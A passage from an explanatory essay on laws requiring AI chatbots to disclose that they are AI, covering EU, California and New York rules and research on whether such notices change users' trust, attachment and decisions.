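Since November 2025, companies that offer AI companions in New York have had to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI, not a human. Eleven other American states and the European Union have also adopted disclosure rules. *Disclosure* here means any notice, label or reminder that an AI is involved or is promoting something. Under most of the new rules, a notice would tell the man who bought the novel only that he was using a chatbot, which he already knew. It could still help him if it made him think about that fact at the right moment, and it could help people who don't know they are using one.

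### Europe: a notice for chatbots, fine print for feeds

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. As published in the European Commission's *Article 50*, it requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Companies must make this clear by the first interaction. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies with systems already on the market had until December 2, but only to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

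A company doesn't have to disclose an AI that is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A looser reading could exempt every famous chatbot, but the Commission points out that people may know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. Its examples of obvious cases include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot on a help page does not qualify, so the bookshop would have to tell the customer who thought a shop assistant was typing. The guidelines were provisional at first, because on July 20 the Commission approved their content but put off formal adoption until it had translated them (European Commission,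 *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

According to the guidelines, the notice is meant to help people avoid relying too much on the AI and judge how far to trust it. The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, conversations with children, and AI companions that people may become attached to. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused. The Commission warns companies about "banner blindness", people's tendency to stop seeing a notice that is always there.

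Some of the systems whose influence is hardest to notice fall outside the rule. The guidelines classify recommender systems and automatic text completion as not interacting directly with people. A company could therefore probably omit this notice from a writing assistant like the one Jakesch and colleagues used to shift opinions about social media.

Feeds come under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act. Its Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and any options for changing them. The act allows this even though the Commission considers terms and conditions an inadequate place for a notice about a chatbot. If the woman on the bus read them, she might learn that watching a clip to the end brings more like it,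 but not that her sister's posts had stopped appearing. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. The act is stricter about advertisements. Article 26 requires platforms to mark each one as it appears, including those for knee braces, and say on whose behalf they are showing it.

### American rules for companions

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows the user is a minor, however, it must always disclose this. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version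 of the bill required three-hour reminders for all users. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, limiting them to minors was one of several amendments that lost the bill some of its support.

SB 243 does not apply to chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the bookshop customer, who is the kind of person a disclosure law should help. However, an older California law forbids businesses to use bots that conceal what they are in order to make a sale.

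The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to state that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The rule makes no exception for adults or for cases where it is obvious that the companion is not human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives its effective date as November 5, 2025.

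An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have required companies to state, in prescribed words, that the companion was a computer program, not a human being, and that it was "unable to feel human emotion". Written notices would have been in bold capitals of at least sixteen points. The enacted rule leaves the wording to companies and does not mention emotion. That omission matters for users who believe a conscious companion is hidden inside the system, because they already agree that it isn't human.

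*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written by three lawyers, compares the twelve state companion chatbot laws passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are communicating with an AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly or continuously. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. All twelve laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and that protection doesn't depend on whether users keep in mind that they are talking to an AI.

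| When the user gets the information | Rules | What the user learns | Level it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | EU Article 50; New York; California, if users could be misled or are known minors | This is an AI, or not a human | Source knowledge |
| At intervals | New York, every three hours; California, every three hours for known minors; EU guidelines, in riskier settings | The same again | Momentary awareness |
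| On request | EU guidelines, when a user asks or seems confused | This is an AI | Source knowledge |
| On reading the terms | Digital Services Act, Article 27 | How the feed generally ranks items | Algorithm awareness, which may help with influence detection |
| Beside each advertisement | Digital Services Act, Article 26 | This is an advertisement, and who is behind it | Influence detection, in part |

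None of the chatbot rules in the table clearly requires the company to tell the man about the publisher's payment. The closest is the European Commission's statement that AI agents, which act for people by making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose whom they are acting for, but a chatbot that recommends a novel may not count as an agent. The Commission also notes that EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product or service. That older law may serve the man better than the AI rules, because the fact he needed was about a payment.

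### Removing the friendliness

A later New York law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, restricts what chatbots may do with minors instead of adding another notice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). From January 1, 2027, companies may not give minors a chatbot that suggests it is alive or feels human emotions, implies a personal relationship with the user, offers personal opinions, flatters, or asks unprompted about feelings. Before offering these features to anyone else, a company must use an approved method to establish that the user isn't a known minor. The law covers general assistants as well as companions, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service, and it leaves the three-hour reminders in place.

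Several of the restricted features, such as warm language, are cues that Lombard and Xu expect to produce social responses. Removing them doesn't require a child to notice, understand or remember anything. If presence researchers are right that people respond to such cues even when they know they are dealing with a machine, removing the cues is more promising than reminding people what it is.

A badly drawn ban can also remove something useful, which is worse than the few seconds wasted by a badly worded notice. The law bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa recounts an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. The law may bar the chatbot from using the allergy information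 to warn the child. The forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as flattery.

### Why tell people at all

People have a right to know whether they are confiding in a person, whatever experiments show about the effects of disclosure. Suppose a woman spends an evening telling "Sam" about her divorce, and the company hides the fact that Sam is software. The company has wronged her, even if Sam's advice was good and she never finds out. A notice respects her right to decide whether to continue, even if she then carries on as before. That right supports one clear notice and an honest answer if she asks, but it is hard to see how it could require repeating the notice every few hours.

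Disclosure is also the obvious remedy for deception. A notice would correct the bookshop customer's false belief, as it would for the people who mistook an automated telephone survey for a human interviewer. The problem is not marginal, since chatbots now write well enough that people often can't tell them from humans. Most people who open a chatbot app on purpose know they are using AI, as the sceptics point out, but people whom a chatbot contacts may not.

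The case for going further is strongest for children, because they may understand less about what a chatbot is and find it harder to keep in mind. That justifies caution, but it doesn't show that reminders work on them. California's version will also be hard to evaluate, because it combines a reminder that the chatbot is AI with advice to take a break. If teenagers log off sooner after seeing it, the advice alone could be the cause.

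The argument for repeating the notice to adults is that source knowledge does not guarantee momentary awareness. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argues that people know what the companion is and still "start to treat it like it is a human". He thinks a reminder interrupts the process by which some people become attached. The law now requires these reminders, and the interruption he describes is close to what presence researchers call a break in presence.

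### The argument that reminders backfire

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could be ineffective or even harmful. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, draws on other people's studies, and they did not run an experiment on reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument, which is about people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for company.

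Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people become attached to chatbots because they lose sight of what they are talking to. But several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion* makes a similar point with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 to which users attributed empathy even though they knew it was a machine. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may therefore achieve nothing.

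A notice that says "not a human" could also strengthen the attachment. According to Campos-Castillo, users open up to a chatbot more readily "precisely because they know it isn't human". A chatbot won't judge a teenager or turn the whole school against her. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them, so the notice might encourage the disclosures that create attachment. In an interview with WUWM (2026), Laestadius adds that the law doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot the way it protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer.

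The weakest step is the assumption that the reminder prompts the user to confide things she would otherwise have kept to herself, even though she knew all along that she was talking to a machine. Experiments with labels suggest the reverse, if anything. People wrote less to a partner labelled as an AI in the study by Kleinert and colleagues, and less to "Chatbot D12" than to "Sam" in a much smaller one. But those participants had signed up for an experiment, and people who seek out a machine because they can't face telling a person may well react differently.

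The third argument is that reminders may cause distress. Some people who get comfort from a chatbot are also sad that it isn't human, and reminding an isolated person of this may make them feel more alone. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thinking. They cite one young person's last message, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The researchers' warning is serious, but a single message can't establish whether a reminder played any part.

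The first and third arguments are hard to reconcile. If users always kept in mind that they were talking to a chatbot, a reminder might bore them, but it could hardly make them sadder. It can hurt only if they have stopped thinking about this for a while and take some comfort in not thinking about it. This is the lapse Bores describes. He and Laestadius agree that users know what they are talking to, and both of their arguments depend on the reminder bringing that knowledge back to mind. But Bores expects the user to step back, while Laestadius expects some users to feel worse and stay.

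Nobody appears to have published an experiment that settles this by comparing companion users who get repeated reminders with similar users who don't. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want to know which wording works best. Researchers could randomly assign adults who already use a companion to receive a notice only at the start, one every three hours, or one delayed until an emotional conversation has ended. They would need to track mood, time spent with the companion and how much people confide in it for weeks, and stop sending reminders to anyone who became distressed.

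The laws have also created a natural experiment. New York began requiring reminders for all users on a known date, when most neighbouring states had no such rule. If companies shared their records, researchers could compare changes in conversation length on each side of the state line. The comparison would fail if companies showed the New York notice everywhere for simplicity. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, includes reviewing the effects of such laws after enactment among its principles for legislators.

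### First, people have to see it

Advertising researchers have long studied labels that people overlook. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people a labelled advertisement presented as an online news story. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. People recognised it more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page than at the top, and when it used a plain word such as "advertising" or "sponsored". A chatbot's notice usually appears at the top or in the first message, so designers may be putting it where people are most likely to skip it. The finding may not apply to chat windows, though, because a customer who gets a notice before typing anything has little else to look at.

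Repetition also makes warnings less effective. Anthony Vance, Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to computer security warnings over a working week. Attention fell as people kept seeing the warnings, then partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people who installed phone apps also became less likely to heed warnings about what those apps could access. Warnings that varied in appearance stayed effective for longer.

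These were warnings about a risk, which people could act on by refusing to install something. A notice that says "this is an AI" gives people nothing to refuse, so they may tune it out even faster. But New York's law helps by not prescribing the words, so companies can vary them. The earlier bill's fixed sentence in bold capitals would have been more conspicuous on the first day but probably less so by the thirtieth. The overnight recovery also slightly favors a notice that appears once a day.

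### Then it has to change something

People's opinions often change once they notice that AI is involved. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments for *The transparency dilemma* and found that people consistently trusted professors, managers, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that using AI for such work is less legitimate. The effect occurred even when people already knew that AI was involved, so it can't be due only to new information.

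These experiments measured trust in the person or organisation using the AI, and a user can distrust a professor for using a chatbot without trusting the chatbot any less. They still bear on disclosure laws, because they suggest that people lose trust in those who disclose their use of AI. A company that volunteers the information may lose customers to one that keeps quiet, unless a rule requires both to disclose. But Schilke and Reimann found that people lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use, so a company that expects to be found out has a reason to disclose first.

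Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, come closer to measuring trust in the chatbot itself. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot behaved in one of 16 ways, such as claiming a romance with the user, describing its own emotions, or mentioning that it was an AI when relevant. Then 628 American adults each rated 15 conversations without being told that the conversations were synthetic.

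The chatbot got lower ratings for likability and for *cognitive trust*, meaning willingness to rely on it as a source of information, when it disclosed that it was an AI. The disclosures did not significantly lower ratings of how human it seemed, which counts against the idea that a notice will work by making a chatbot seem less like a person. A second study, with 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, produced similar effects.

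The raters were reading someone else's conversation, so they had no relationship at stake and no decision to make. Behaviour that made the chatbot seem like a companion also lowered their trust, and claims of a romantic relationship lowered all four ratings in the first study. So the raters may have disliked anything that got in the way of the answer. A reader who sees "I am an AI" in reply to a question about the time may find it irritating without learning anything. The study did not measure reliance. Anthis and colleagues cite other research in which boilerplate disclaimers had little effect in real use.

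Disclosure has a harder time changing people's behaviour and their opinions on the topic itself. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages changed opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's opinions changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

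Here people noticed and understood the label and had it in front of them with the argument, so lack of awareness can't explain why it failed. But the label may not have failed, because learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument better or worse, and someone who judged it on its merits would ignore the label. The result for sponsored labels in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues is more troubling, because those labels carried information that should have mattered, yet they did not clearly reduce sponsored choices.

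### Why less trust can mean worse decisions

It is tempting to read a fall in trust after a label as a success, since the worry was that people trust AI too much. But calibration depends on which answers people stop accepting. Take Maya again, the invented user who accepts all 80 of her assistant's right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones. Two labels might affect her like this:

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
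|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| A label makes her accept a tenth fewer answers of both kinds | 72 | 13.5 | 78.5 |
| A label makes her check the doubtful ones | 78 | 8 | 90 |

The label in the second row lowers her trust and her over-reliance, but it makes her decisions worse because she loses eight right answers to avoid one and a half wrong ones. If a label reduces acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same proportion, it increases correct decisions only when the person had been accepting more wrong answers than right ones, which is rare with a decent assistant.

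Whether general suspicion helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Maya accepts 80 right answers for every 15 wrong ones, so general suspicion would benefit her if accepting a wrong answer did more than 80/15, or about 5.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of advice on medication, but it is unlikely to be true of film recommendations. A notice with the same wording in both conversations doesn't help her distinguish the two cases.

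The notice "This is an AI" applies equally to every answer the assistant gives, so it can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones unless it prompts her to check. An important exception is a user who thought a doctor was answering. She would have based her trust on how reliable doctors are, and the notice corrects that standard. Once a user knows the source, hearing about it again gives her no further evidence about any particular answer.

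Schilke and Reimann measured trust, as did Anthis and colleagues, but neither team measured whether people accepted the right answers, so neither can distinguish the second row from the third. A regulator who judges a notice by asking people afterwards how much they trust the chatbot can't distinguish them either.

### At the start, on a timer, or beside the choice

A notice at the start is easy to provide and works well to correct a false belief before the person acts on it. The bookshop customer would learn who was typing before he took any advice, which is reason enough to require the notice. It does little for someone who chose to open a chatbot, and it can't do much about a lapse in awareness that begins twenty minutes later.

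A timed reminder is meant to counter that lapse, but most conversations end well before the three-hour mark, so many users will only ever see the opening notice. In the two-state model, with one message and reply a minute, a reminder every three hours would lower the share of turns on which user A overlooks the AI from 75% to about 74%. For user C, who lapses much more slowly, the share would fall to about 65%. A company could send reminders far more often, but that would annoy people and teach them to ignore the message. The timer also takes no account of what is being said, so a reminder may arrive while someone is asking about a pasta recipe, or just after she has written that nobody else would miss her. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's idea of pausing reminders at the wrong moments is sensible, but it requires software that can recognise those moments.

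A notice shown at the point of influence can be both timely and specific. Just before the man bought the novel, the chatbot could have told him, "The publisher of this book pays us to recommend it." He would have learned this about one of the three books while he could still choose differently. He would also have had a reason to doubt a particular answer, which Maya's first label did not provide.

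Salvi's labels were roughly of this kind, however, and their effect was uncertain, perhaps because the chatbot kept underselling the other books. A stronger remedy would be for the company to show every book's plain catalogue description beside the notice, or to not let the chatbot write the sales pitch at all. The company also can't disclose an influence it doesn't know about. It knows about a payment, but it may not know that a warm tone is making people agree with wrong answers, and it would struggle to identify the sentence where this happens.

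The notice about the publisher differs from the ordinary one in both timing and content. Researchers could find out which matters more by giving everyone the same sales pitch and varying the two separately. Half would read only that they were talking to an AI, and half would also read that the publisher was paying. In each half, some would see the notice at the start and others beside the book. If knowing about the payment protects people whenever they learn of it, a single notice at the start that discloses the payment would be enough. If even the plain AI notice protects people when it appears beside the book, that would be the best evidence yet that a lapse in momentary awareness had been doing harm.

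The woman's feed already labels advertisements, and the platform could add a line to other posts, such as "You're seeing this because you watched three videos about knees." That might stop her concluding that everyone her age has bad knees. But labels on the posts she sees can't show her what the feed left out. To learn that, she would need something like FeedVis, the program that showed Facebook users what the site had held back, or at least an occasional message that her sister had posted nine times this month and the feed had shown her none of it.
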